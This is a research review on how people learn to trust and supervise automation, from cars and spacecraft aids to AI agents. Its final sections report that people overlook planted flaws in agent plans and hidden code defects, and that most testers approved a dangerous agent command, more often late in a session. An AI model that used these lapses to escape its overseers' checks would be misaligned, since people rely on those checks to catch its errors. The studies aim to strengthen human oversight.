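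The drivers given the correct description and those given the idealised one came to agree about what the system could do, but their trust in it moved apart. The simple learning models do not predict this, because in them shared experience brings people's estimates together. Trust must therefore have included something besides an estimate of the system's reliability.

The dissertation concludes that failures do not reduce trust if drivers know about them beforehand. This fits the drivers who were given the correct description, but it does not fully explain the results for those given the idealised one. By the second drive, they also knew about the problems because they had experienced them. They paid less attention to another task when the same situations came up again, which shows that they remembered, but their trust still fell.

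Trust may depend on whether drivers learn of a problem from the description or discover it themselves. A driver who discovers a problem that the description left out may reasonably wonder what else it left out. Lee and See would count this as damage to trust in the designers' purpose, which good performance would not necessarily repair. Beggiato and Krems' results are compatible with this account but do not test it. A direct test would be to give some drivers an apology and a full list of limits after the first drive, and measure whether their trust recovered.

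Trust recovered after unexplained failures in the Ulm experiments, where the car stopped safely, and in Ebinger and colleagues' simulator, where it went back to driving normally. But Beggiato and Krems' drivers met the same problems on every drive and had to deal with them. Trust has less opportunity to recover when a failure keeps happening.

### Warnings that experience does not confirm

Beggiato and Krems also had participants do a visual task on a screen during each drive, and counted how much they completed, assuming that drivers who expected trouble would work more slowly. Drivers given the correct description slowed down on the task when a situation arose that the system might not handle, while those given the idealised description did so only after they had experienced the problem once.

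Problems that drivers had read about but that never occurred tended to disappear from their mental models, and drivers were already less alert to them by the second drive. Without confirmation, the warnings lost much of their effect on attention after 56 km, although they had lowered trust at the start.

Drivers are right to stop expecting an invented problem, but they cannot tell it from a real one that happens once a year. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, 2015), fifteen people who had never used adaptive cruise control read the owner's manual, then drove the same route on real roads ten times in two months. The limits they never met tended to disappear from their mental models, even though the manual's warnings were true.

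Two processes could produce this loss. A driver who has followed thirty motorcycles without trouble has some reason to doubt a warning about them, while one who has not seen a motorcycle since reading the manual has simply forgotten the warning. Beggiato and colleagues recommend periodically reminding drivers of the system's limits, for example on the car's display. A reminder should help the driver who forgot, but the driver who doubts the warning needs to hear that the failure is rare and that thirty uneventful encounters are to be expected.

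Neither experiment can separate forgetting from doubt, because everyone drove between the tests. A group that read the manual and then stayed away from the car for two months would show how much people forget without any contrary experience.

The dissertation also argues that giving drivers more information about potential problems is better in the long run. The experiment supports this for trust, since even the unnecessary warnings lowered it only at the start, but the case is weaker for attention. If drivers no longer keep unconfirmed warnings in mind by the second drive, a longer list will not keep them attentive for long unless they are reminded of it.

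### Long studies without a comparison

Beggiato and colleagues gave all 15 drivers in their road study the same manual, so the study can show how quickly informed drivers learn to use, trust and accept the system, but not whether reading the manual made any difference. Learning, trust and acceptance followed a power law, in which each doubling of practice brings the same proportional change. For example, if a task takes 20 seconds on the first drive and 14 on the second, it should take about 10 on the fourth and 7 on the eighth. All the measures levelled off after the fifth drive, or about 185 km and three and a half hours, and trust did not decline afterwards.

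However, a single route includes only a limited range of situations. Drivers who have stopped learning on one road may start again on another, so the 185 km should not be treated as a general estimate of how much driving it takes to get to know a system.

Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022), in *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences*, followed new owners for six months. Their participants had bought their first car with adaptive cruise control within the previous six weeks, and had learned about it in whatever way they liked. Thirty-seven of them took the same test of knowledge six times:

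| | Week 1 | Week 24 | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the system works | 89.5% | 87.8% | 0.51 |
| Where it fails | 57.5% | 65.9% | 0.07 |
| All questions | 68.6% | 74.9% | 0.08 |
| Confidence in the answers | 70.6% | 84.1% | below 0.001 |

The gain on limits is about one more correct answer out of 15, which could be due to chance or to practice at the test. The rise in confidence is much clearer. The owners became surer of their answers without becoming much more accurate. However, comparing the last two rows at week 24 is not enough to show overconfidence, because the lowest possible confidence score was 25%.

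The gain may have been small partly because the study started late. If most learning happens in the first few hours of use, many owners had probably done most of theirs before the first test. Carney and colleagues found that experience did not correct the remaining gaps in many owners' knowledge. Their study is therefore better evidence about this than about how the effects of an introduction fade.

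Owners also varied widely around the average. Carney and colleagues sorted them by their knowledge and confidence at the end of the six months. Twelve had weak knowledge but high confidence, and their knowledge scores had fallen by 3.6 points over that time while their confidence had risen by 18.5. Eight others had strong knowledge and less confidence, and their knowledge scores had risen by 25 points. Sorting people by their final scores exaggerates this contrast, because anyone who happened to do badly on the last test will also seem to have declined. Even so, a manufacturer cannot assume that confident owners have learned the system's limits.

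At the end of the study, 27 owners drove a simulator in which the cruise control failed to respond to a slow motorcycle, roadworks and a car at the edge of the lane. Carney and colleagues compared them with drivers from an earlier study who had received either thorough training or very little. The owners knew more about the cruise control than the drivers with little training, but less than the thoroughly trained drivers. The thoroughly trained drivers reacted significantly sooner than the owners to the motorcycle, but not to the other two hazards.

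Six months of ordinary use therefore did not replace a good introduction, at least for knowledge. But the comparison does not show how much the trained drivers would have retained after six months of driving. It also combines two studies with different participants. Nobody tested the owners' driving at the start, so it is unclear whether their reactions had improved.

### Behaviour after knowledge has settled

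People may keep changing how they supervise a system long after they have learned how it works. In *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) taught people with no experience of driver assistance to operate a Level 2 car, then lent them the car for six to eight weeks. The drivers had the automation on more than 70% of the time. The car warned them more often as the weeks passed, which Strayer and colleagues take as a sign that their monitoring had become more relaxed.

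Strayer and colleagues also tested the drivers on two stretches of highway before and after the loan. Before the loan, the drivers paid more attention to the road with the automation on than when they drove manually. After it, they paid significantly less attention with the automation on than they had before, on the easier stretch. Recordings of brain activity showed no such loss, so the evidence is mixed.

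Over time, the drivers also did more things unrelated to driving while at the wheel. This happened whether the automation was on or off, so they may simply have grown used to the car or the cameras in it. Training did not prevent any of these changes, but because every driver received it, the study cannot show whether it delayed them.

Trust may not predict well how drivers react to a failure after long use. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, compared 26 drivers, some experienced with adaptive cruise control and others who had never used it. The users' mental model of the system influenced how they reacted when it failed, but trust had no detectable effect. With so few drivers, the study could have missed a real effect of trust, and Pipkorn and colleagues did find one on the Swedish test track.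 Still, if drivers' reactions depend on knowing the system's limits, it is more worrying that they forget warnings their experience hasn't confirmed than that their trust falls temporarily.

### Comparing the studies

The table lists the studies that followed people over more than one day. Only the first two varied the introduction.

| Study | Exposure | Beliefs | Trust | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
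| Barg-Walkow and Rogers | 2 or 4 days | High estimates corrected after a day, low ones persisted | Not reported separately | Few differences between groups |
| Beggiato and Krems | 3 drives in 6 weeks | Converged; unconfirmed warnings faded | Rose, except after the idealised description | Warned drivers were careful from the start, others after one encounter |
| Beggiato and colleagues | 10 drives in 2 months | Limits not met tended to disappear | Rose, then levelled off after 5 drives | Learning levelled off after 5 drives |
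| Strayer and colleagues | 6 to 8 weeks of commuting | Drivers stayed aware of the risks | Drivers said they trusted the car but kept monitoring it | More warnings; less attention on the easier highway |
| Carney and colleagues | 6 months of ownership | Small gain in knowledge, large gain in confidence | Not measured | Tested only at the end |

The number of days or weeks a study lasts can mislead readers about how much people learned. Four consecutive days with an aid could easily provide more observations than Beggiato and Krems' three drives over six weeks. Those drives totalled 168 km, less than the 185 km that drivers on real roads needed before their trust levelled off. Trust fell among the drivers who received the idealised description, but it might have stabilised, or even recovered, if they had kept driving.

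Comparing new users with experienced ones does not solve this problem. Anthropic's figures for experienced users of Claude Code, for instance, leave out anyone who disliked the agent and gave up early. To learn how much of an introduction's effect remains after six months, researchers would have to randomly assign new users to different introductions and follow all of them, including those who stop using the system. The question is still a practical one for car dealers. In May 2026, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* recommended that dealers give buyers information about the features of their particular car, but called for more research on what that information should contain, what form it should take, and when and how to provide it.

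## Practice and exposure to failures before real use

Familiarisation is any preparation before real use. A car dealer can give a buyer the manual, play a video in which the car prompts its driver to take over, or take the buyer for a drive that includes such a prompt. Similarly, the laboratory technician could read that the robot may fail to detect glass doors, watch a colleague stop it in front of one, or hold the stop button while a trainer sends it towards a sheet of clear plastic.

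The technician can learn that the failure is possible by reading about it, and can also see what it looks like by watching it. Practice adds details that are hard to describe, such as how late the robot normally brakes and how long it takes to find the button with a sample in one hand. People can also learn how quickly they respond, which matters because drivers judge their own reaction times poorly. A technician who presses the button too late in practice learns that they don't look at the robot often enough.

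### Four kinds of preparation for a takeover

In one driving-simulator experiment, researchers varied how they prepared people for a Level 3 car's takeover requests. Some drivers got no preparation, some got a description, some experienced a request, and some got both. All four groups then faced two takeover situations. They rated their trust in the automation before and after using it.

Preparation improved takeovers more in the first situation than in the second. By the second, the unprepared drivers had already been through one takeover and had gained some of the practice they had missed. Preparation therefore mostly helped drivers learn earlier what they would soon have learned on the drive anyway. Learning it earlier is still very useful if the first takeover happens on a busy motorway, where a driver may not get a second chance to learn.

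Trust rose in every group as people used the car. Drivers who had received no preparation trusted it most, both before and after using it, so a manufacturer that judged its training by trust ratings would have concluded that it was better to provide none.

Lower trust can accompany better performance because takeover requests reflect a limit of the system. People who have not heard about these requests may imagine a more capable car that never hands back control, so the prepared drivers' lower trust ratings may have been more accurate.

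Lower trust may not be why drivers who practised were better at taking over. A driver who has rehearsed knows what the alarm sounds like and what to do with their hands and feet, and could respond well while trusting the car completely. To separate these explanations, researchers could let people practise a takeover and then reassure half of them that takeover requests are very rare. If the reassured drivers trusted the car more and still took over just as well, the improvement would come from skill, and the lower trust would be a side effect of practice.

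The unprepared drivers' trust also rose, even though their drive included two takeover requests. Perhaps the requests seemed minor because the car drove competently the rest of the time, whereas the preparation mostly taught people about the requests. If so, a practice session with more ordinary driving would lower trust less.

### The first-failure effect

People often cope much worse with the first failure of an automated system than with later ones. Researchers call this the first-failure effect. After a long run of successes, people have stopped checking the system, and they may not recognise the failure or know how to respond. Experiencing one failure largely corrects these problems.

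The effect makes driving studies hard to compare. Most experiments on takeover requests, but not all, begin with a training session, so their drivers have already had their first takeover before measurement begins. In Körber, Baseler and Bengler's experiment, for example, both groups had responded to a request during the introductory drive. Such studies may underestimate the difficulties of a new owner who has never received a takeover request.

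A training course can use the effect by making sure the first failure happens during training. The best evidence that this works comes from *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), a Berlin laboratory study of engineering students supervising a simulated spacecraft. The spacecraft's life-support system kept oxygen, pressure and temperature in range automatically. When something broke, an automated aid was supposed to raise the alarm, name the fault and list the steps for dealing with it.

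The students could check all of this themselves. Each reading stayed hidden until they clicked on it and vanished after ten seconds, so the computer's log showed exactly which readings they had looked at. They also had two small side tasks to keep them busy.

All the students heard that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. Half of them then saw it handle all ten practice faults correctly, while the other half saw it raise no alarm for two of the ten. The second group had to record every fault they found, and the experimenter gave them feedback on their records, which may have contributed to what they learned.

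In the test that followed, 14 faults occurred in 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a false diagnosis for the last.

| | Warned only | Warned and exposed to missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before faults 1 to 9, with no alarm showing | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |

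Only 23 students remained in the analysis, and the percentages for the first missed alarm correspond to 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11. Chance alone would still rarely produce so large a gap (p < 0.01). The experiment had no group that received no warning, so it cannot show whether the warning helped a little or not at all, but the warning was clearly not enough. A single missed alarm then had the same effect on most of the warned students as it had already had on the others in training.

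### Errors that remain

An omission error is overlooking a fault because no alarm sounded. In 1988, an airliner crew forgot to set the wing flaps and took off without them because the warning system was not working. The aircraft crashed and 14 people died. A commission error is following a recommendation that is wrong.

Missed alarms in training did not make students less likely to commit commission errors, which here meant accepting a false diagnosis from the aid. Both groups checked about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, and 74% of all students accepted the false diagnosis at the end, with almost no difference between the groups. By then, both groups had seen the aid miss two faults. Students had learned not to assume that all was well when the aid gave no alarm, but most still believed its diagnoses.

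An earlier experiment in the same laboratory, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, found the reverse. Its 24 participants used a similar aid. The half who met false diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told that failures might occur, though still not always completely. They did not check more while the aid was reporting no fault.

In Lee and See's terms, the students' trust had functional specificity, because they trusted the alarm and the diagnosis separately. That is reasonable, since a failed alarm is little evidence about whether the diagnosis is sound. But trainers therefore have to stage a failure of every function that matters. For example, practice in stopping the robot at a glass door doesn't teach a technician to check whether it left the tray on the right bench.

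In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tested how long the effect of an early failure lasts. Their 88 engineering students supervised a similar spacecraft with an aid that also carried out the repairs once they confirmed its diagnosis. For half of the students, the first diagnosis of the session was wrong. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one. Two of the 44 students who had seen an early wrong diagnosis accepted the final wrong one, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not (p < 0.03).

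Among the students who worked through 20 correct diagnoses over about two hours, the early failure caused a sharp drop in trust, which took roughly all 20 diagnoses to recover. Students who had experienced the early failure also checked more, opening 97.4% of the necessary readings compared with 92.0% for the others, but this gap showed no sign of closing.

Manzey and colleagues conclude that a failure affects behaviour for longer than it affects trust. Ebinger and colleagues found the opposite in a simulated car, where drivers soon went back to their videos while their trust was still recovering. One possible reason is that the students in Manzey's study had learned to check as part of their job, whereas for the drivers, looking at the road only interrupted their entertainment.

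The error counts are weaker evidence that the protection lasts. Among students tested after 5 correct diagnoses, 6 of the 22 who had not seen an early failure accepted the false diagnosis, compared with none of the 22 who had. After 20 correct diagnoses, 3 students without an early failure and 2 with one accepted it. Nearly all of the benefit came from students who had seen a failure recently. These numbers are too small to show whether the benefit faded or lasted two hours, let alone the months between failures of a good system.

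Some students accepted a wrong diagnosis even after opening every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Of the 11 who accepted the last diagnosis, 5 had done this, and 4 of those 5 could not correctly report what they had just looked at. In the same paper's first experiment, 11 of the 18 students who accepted a false diagnosis had also opened every reading they needed. Students who caught the error slowed down when the readings did not fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than usual.

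Training that rewards people for opening the right readings could teach them to click without thinking. A better exercise might hide the automated aid's diagnosis until the trainee has said what the readings mean. Manzey and colleagues did not test this, and it would take longer, but it would at least show which trainees look at the readings without taking them in.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that simple practice cannot overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, the tendency behind omission and commission errors. The Berlin experiments are compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate". They also suggest that simple practice does so little because people who see an aid work throughout the practice session learn to expect it to work.

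### Manuals, tutorials and lessons for drivers

Airlines had a similar argument about training decades ago. They first lengthened their manuals to cover cockpit automation. The operations manual for the Boeing 727 had 342 pages in 1970, a typical one for the 757 had 1,500 in 1983, and the current one for the Airbus A320 has about 2,700. Airlines then began to teach pilots how the automation works, how it affects their attention, and how it has changed their job. Pilots who deferred too readily to the automation received "turn-it-off training".

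Advocates of training for drivers point to the crash rate of American airlines, which stayed level from 1983 to 1996, while advanced autopilots spread to half the fleet, and fell in the following years as the new training became common. The timing suggests that the training helped, though many other things could have changed over the same period. Pilots also continue to learn alongside a more experienced colleague, which few drivers do after passing their test.

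A comparable course for drivers would start with what the car can do. In one survey, a fifth of drivers did not know whether their own car had certain automated functions. The functions' names are little help, because "lane keeping" can mean that the car steers, that it pushes back when the driver drifts out of the lane, or that it only sounds a warning. Drivers also need to know where the sensors are, since mud from a puddle can disable the radar behind the grille and a mattress on the roof can block the camera.

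The course would also cover the driver's own alertness. Vigilance declines within about 15 to 20 minutes, and faster when a machine is doing the work, so a tired driver who switches on the automation to be safe may become even less alert. A driver who has decided beforehand when not to use the system does not have to make that decision while drowsy.

Much of this can be taught in a leaflet, but some of it requires practice. People using automated steering and speed control tend to move their feet away from the brake pedal, and sometimes underneath it. An instructor in the passenger seat can correct that in a minute, but someone reading about it at home can't practise keeping their feet in the right place.

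Such training usually aims to improve users' understanding of the system. In *Does training improve users' mental models about adaptive cruise control?*, Hungund, Pai and Pradhan (2024) start from evidence that many drivers are poorly informed about the systems in their cars and earlier studies in which training seemed to help. But a driver can understand a system better without getting better at taking over from it.

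*Is text-based user manual enough?* (Chen, Guo and Ebnali, 2023) compared a written guide, a video and an interactive guide in a simulator study of conditionally automated driving, and measured both knowledge and takeover performance. In written tests, people who had used the written guide scored lower than both other groups on strategic knowledge, and lower than the video group on procedural knowledge (roughly, how to operate the system). The interactive guide improved takeover performance. A manufacturer that tested only knowledge would have had little reason to choose the interactive guide over the cheaper video.

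Learners also need motivation to finish the lesson. In a thesis on teaching drivers about automation, Feinauer found that feedback on learners' progress increased their motivation. In a subsequent simulator study with 65 people, game-like instruction improved participants' motivation, their mental models and how they relied on the car. Motivation matters more for car owners than for the Berlin students, who were paid to attend.

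Dealers can teach buyers, and about half of drivers in one survey said they would like to learn there, but the quality of instruction varies greatly. None of these methods reaches someone who borrows a car. People who rent or borrow cars have to apply what they learned from another model, so general lessons, such as how to tell from the dashboard whether the automation is on, should be more useful to them than the position of a particular button.

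### Onboarding for AI decision aids

Developers of AI aids call this kind of preparation onboarding. Two early studies show the difference between preparing people to accept errors and teaching them to catch errors.

*Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) studied an assistant that detected meeting requests in emails with 50% accuracy. The study tested several ways of setting people's expectations before first use, including showing them the assistant's accuracy and examples of how it worked. Users prepared in these ways accepted the assistant more readily. People also judged it very differently depending on whether it mostly missed real requests or mostly flagged emails that contained none, although both versions were equally accurate.

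Acceptance is a sensible goal for an email assistant, whose errors are easy to see and correct, but it would be a poor goal for the spacecraft aid, because the students made mistakes by accepting it. People also cannot learn from an accuracy figure which half of the assistant's answers to ignore.

In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022) tried to teach people when to defer to an AI model. Online workers first practised on examples that an algorithm had chosen to represent the model's strengths and weaknesses, and received help in generalising from them. They then answered questions that required combining facts from several passages, with the model's help. Workers who drew the right lessons from the practice did better at the task.

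That qualification weakens the result, because workers who drew the right lessons may already have been more careful or more able, and might have done better without any teaching. A fair test would compare everyone who received the lesson, including those who didn't learn from it, with everyone who did not receive it.

Each aid also had one narrow job. Practice examples can cover many of a meeting detector's errors, but a general-purpose assistant can fail at drafting a contract in ways unrelated to its failures at arithmetic. If people learn about each function separately, as the Berlin students did, a short onboarding session for such an assistant will not teach them about most of its weaknesses.

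### Time, lost skill and distrust

Thorough practice takes time. The Berlin students attended two four-hour sessions for the 2008 experiment and three days of sessions for the 2012 one. But most of the preparation went into learning an unfamiliar job, and the staged failures added very little. Both groups in 2008 practised on ten faults, and for one group the aid stayed silent on two of them. Where an employer already runs practice sessions, adding failures should take little extra time.

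Car buyers seldom get a practice session in which they could experience failures. One answer is to teach them during their first drive. *First encounters with the automated vehicle* describes a tutorial of this kind for a car with both Level 2 and Level 3 automation, and reports a simulator study of it with 32 people. Teaching on the first drive avoids a separate lesson, but on a real road a Level 2 driver would have to follow the tutorial while supervising the car, when they know least about it. Anything that needs concentration seems safer to teach during Level 3 driving or while the car is parked.

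Automation can also erode the skills that supervisors need when it fails. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, 56 students managed spacecraft faults by hand, then with or without one of three aids, and finally by hand again. Most groups were better at stabilising the spacecraft by the end. Students whose aid had carried out the repairs did not improve as much, although they kept up their ability to diagnose faults. They had kept checking diagnoses but stopped doing repairs, so they lost the benefit of practice only in repairs.

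This happened within a single day. A driver who practises one takeover at the dealer's and then lets the car drive for a year may lose much more. A dashboard reminder can refresh the driver's knowledge but not their manual skill, so refresher practice should concentrate on the tasks the automation normally does.

Staged failures may also make people trust a system too little. The practice malfunction in the Ulm experiment (Kraus et al., 2019, *The more you know*) did not have this effect, but that car announced its malfunction and stopped safely. A false diagnosis with no sign that anything is wrong is more alarming, and the students in Manzey and colleagues' study took about two hours to regain trust after one.

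Extra checking also takes effort. Students in the 2008 study who had experienced missed alarms opened about a third more readings per minute while no alarm was showing. This was well worth the effort with an aid that missed 2 of the 14 test faults, but most of it would be wasted with an aid that missed 1 fault in 10,000.

Training has to exaggerate how often a system fails, because otherwise trainees would probably never see a failure. Suppose the technician starts with no opinion about the robot, practises ten runs in which the trainer stages two failures, and counts the staged failures as real ones. In the beta-binomial model, they will estimate the robot's reliability at 75%. After 100 perfect runs at work, their estimate will be only about 97%, which is far too low if the robot fails once in 10,000 runs.

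The trainer can reduce this problem by telling trainees that the failures were staged and how rare they are in normal use. Trainees should then learn what a failure looks like without assuming that the practice session shows how the robot usually performs. It is unclear how well people can do this. If they believe the reassurance too completely, they may stop checking for the failures they have learned to recognise.

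## Announcing each action or plan before it is carried out

A system can announce each action just before carrying it out, so that supervisors don't have to rely on what they remember from reading or practice. For example, the hospital robot might play the recording "Taking the tray to the north door" at the start of every run.

The effect of a notice like this has little time to fade, because the robot gives a new one on each run. Each notice concerns a single event, so the technician can check it within seconds by looking at which door the robot approaches. But each one also takes up the technician's attention. If the robot makes 200 runs a day and each notice takes three seconds to take in, listening to them all takes ten minutes a day, whereas an information sheet that takes ten minutes to read only has to be read once.

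People can also come to rely on notices instead of watching the system, as some of Zhu's participants did. This works as long as the notices are accurate and people keep listening to them. A technician who stops watching the system and later stops listening to the notices supervises it less than one who never received notices.

### Notices in an automated car

In *Look who's talking now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) tested when an automated car should explain its actions. Their 32 participants rode in a simulated Level 4 car, which handles the whole drive without needing a human to take over. Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes, with three unexpected events per drive, such as a police car approaching from behind.

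Each person took four drives, in an order that varied from person to person. On one drive, the car gave no explanation. On another, it gave an explanation seven seconds before it acted, such as "Rerouting, traffic reported ahead." On a third, it gave the explanation within a second after it acted. On the remaining drive, the car explained what it was about to do and, seven seconds later, asked the driver to approve.

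Participants trusted the car significantly more when it explained its actions beforehand than when it gave no explanation (p = 0.013), explained them later (p = 0.018) or asked for approval (p = 0.04). They also preferred this car to the silent one and to the one that asked for approval. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ detectably, but both were low on average (2.6 out of 7 for anxiety and 3.5 out of 20 for workload), so an explanation had little room to reduce either.

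When Du and colleagues averaged trust across the drives with earlier and later explanations, it was not significantly higher than in drives without explanations (p = 0.48).

When participants ranked the four methods at the end, they placed requests for approval about as high as advance explanations, but they had given the car that made requests lower trust ratings and judged it less intelligent. The ranking form described each method in words, so participants may have ranked how they thought a car should behave, whereas they rated the car they had just ridden in. One request, "Unclear lane lines, reroute?", also revealed a weakness that the other drives did not.

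That request points to a flaw in the design, which used a different set of events for each method. The drive without explanations included a swerving vehicle that was absent from the drive with advance explanations. Some of the difference in trust could come from the events.

The experiment also cannot show how the effect changes over time. Each person heard three advance explanations without a request, all of them true, and rated the car once afterwards. After a month of commuting, passengers might still value the explanations, know the car well enough not to need them, or have stopped paying attention to them. Because the car made no mistakes and participants could not take control, the higher ratings do not show better-calibrated trust or greater reliance.

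### What the system will do and why

Most of the car's explanations combined an action with a reason, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. An earlier simulator study by Koo and colleagues, which Du and colleagues review, did so by telling drivers how a semi-automated car was acting, why, or both, before it acted. Drivers felt most positive when they heard only the reason but drove most safely when they heard both, so choosing messages by how drivers felt would not have led to the safest ones. They drove least safely when they heard only how the car was acting.

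Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022), in *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, compared four versions of a virtual robot in an online search-and-rescue game. Each of the 72 participants worked with one version. The first was silent, the second said what it was doing, and the third also explained why. The fourth adapted its messages based on how relevant they were and how much time pressure the team was under.

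People trusted and understood the robot more when it communicated, and there was no evidence that its messages or reasons increased their workload. Giving reasons made people rely on it more. When the human and the robot depended heavily on each other, only the robot that gave reasons improved people's awareness of the situation compared with a silent one.

These results favour giving reasons, but greater reliance on the robot is an improvement only if the robot is reliable. With about 18 people per version, the study could also have missed a moderate increase in workload. The participants worked with the robot and needed its information to do their own part of the job, whereas the hospital technician, who has blood samples to label, may find the same messages distracting.

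A more recent experiment, reported in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026), found no clear benefit from explanations. Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. One group received a full explanation of each action, another received a contrastive explanation, and a third received no explanation. A contrastive explanation covers only why the system did one thing instead of another. In Winikoff's example, an agent takes its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation lists six beliefs, goals and preferences, including the belief that a colleague with a coffee machine is out of the office. The contrastive explanation includes only that the agent has its own card and prefers using it to borrowing someone else's.

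Among the 104 people in the analysis, neither contrastive nor full explanations raised trust compared with no explanation, though contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones. In two of the six scenarios, people who had read the full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who had read no explanation (p = 0.010 and p = 0.012). These were also the two scenarios in which participants preferred the full explanation when shown both kinds.

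But each of Winikoff's scenarios described the situation and what the system did before explaining why. The lack of a benefit therefore agrees with Du and colleagues' result for late explanations and is not evidence against early ones. The harm from full explanations is more relevant to advance notices, since six reasons are probably even harder to take in when someone has only seven seconds. Winikoff suggests that length or complexity lowered people's confidence, but did not test this separately.

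### Plans that AI agents show before they start

An AI agent can announce a series of actions by showing the user a plan before it starts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people notice when such a plan is wrong. In the study, 248 people used an assistant based on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model already old at the time, for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. The assistant's original plans were sound for three tasks and flawed for the other three. Some participants could edit the plans, some could correct each action as the assistant carried it out, some could do both, and 63 could do neither.

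The table shows how many of those 63 people trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome, and how often it did.

| Task | Plan quality (1 to 5) | Trusted the plan | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Television repair booking | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Alarm setting | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Return flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

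On average, 86% of participants trusted the flawed plans and 87% trusted the sound ones, so trust hardly depended on the quality of the plan. It also hardly depended on the result. The researchers counted trust in the credit card plan as a mistake because the plan was imperfect, but the assistant usually completed that task correctly. The trip plan was sound, but the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request.

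Flaws in a plan can be hard to see. The currency plan, for example, put both exchanges into one step. The assistant could carry out only one action per step, so it left one exchange out. A tutorial had explained this rule, but someone who had forgotten it would see a plan that mentioned everything they had asked for. A supervisor therefore needs a mental model of the agent to judge its plan, and the plan alone may not provide one.

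He and colleagues blame the misplaced trust on how plausible the plans looked. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement". This explanation is reasonable, but every participant saw a plan, so the study cannot show whether people would have trusted the assistant any less if it had started work without showing them one.

Letting people edit the plans did not make their trust more accurate. Editing slightly improved the currency plan, from 2.0 to about 2.3, but on average it worsened all three plans that were already sound. Among people who could not correct individual actions, the share of correct results for the alarm fell from 95% to 75% when they could edit the plan. Editing also made the work more mentally demanding and frustrating. Correcting individual actions helped more with the trip to Japan, raising the share of correct results from 6% to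 23%.

Agents have improved a great deal since GPT-3.5, so these failure rates are a poor guide to how often current agents fail. Plausible errors may well remain hard to spot, because better agents make fewer of the obvious mistakes that would put people on their guard.

### Making people examine a plan

If people accept plans because they look right, forcing them to think about the content might help. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 214 people and five writing tasks. For each task, participants saw an AI system's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans had a planted flaw (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), which the draft reproduced.

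Before giving their final verdict, some participants had to work out what the AI system had assumed in one of the steps. Others had to pick the most important step and imagine what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked a "Proceed" button.

The only significant difference in missed flaws was between people who looked for assumptions, who missed the fewest, and people who imagined a changed step, who missed the most. Neither exercise, alone or combined with the other, worked significantly better than the "Proceed" button. Participants nevertheless found imagining a changed step more helpful.

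Ghosh and colleagues also fitted a model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks. In that model, people who looked for assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback, though their raw accuracy was the highest of any group. Flawed plans also came out as easier to judge than sound ones, the opposite of the raw figures. Both reversals would make sense if the model was accidentally set up to predict wrong verdicts instead of right ones. If so, looking for assumptions did help. Until the researchers clear this up, the exercise is promising, but its benefit is not established.

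It may matter that people had to find the assumptions themselves. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes an interface that instead stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions for people checking a record of the agent's work. They found errors faster and became more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

A supervisor who misses a flaw in the plan may also miss it in the result. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work sometimes contained defects that caused no visible failure. Participants often missed these defects while feeling highly confident, in some cases because they had run only generic checks.

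### Repeated requests for approval

Programming agents typically stop, display a command and wait for the user to allow it, which may happen dozens or hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone does not prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably harmless.

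Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary requests. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The decline fits habituation, in which people respond less to something as it recurs. But even early in a session, about five testers in six approved the dangerous command, so repetition cannot be the main reason they missed it. The testers were also working in a test environment, where none of their own projects were at risk. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment of the dangerous command at random. If it did not, the people who got through 50 requests may have been those who clicked fastest. The company published the figures to support replacing these requests with its own automated check.

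People approve dangerous commands partly because the requests contain too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do to the files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line.

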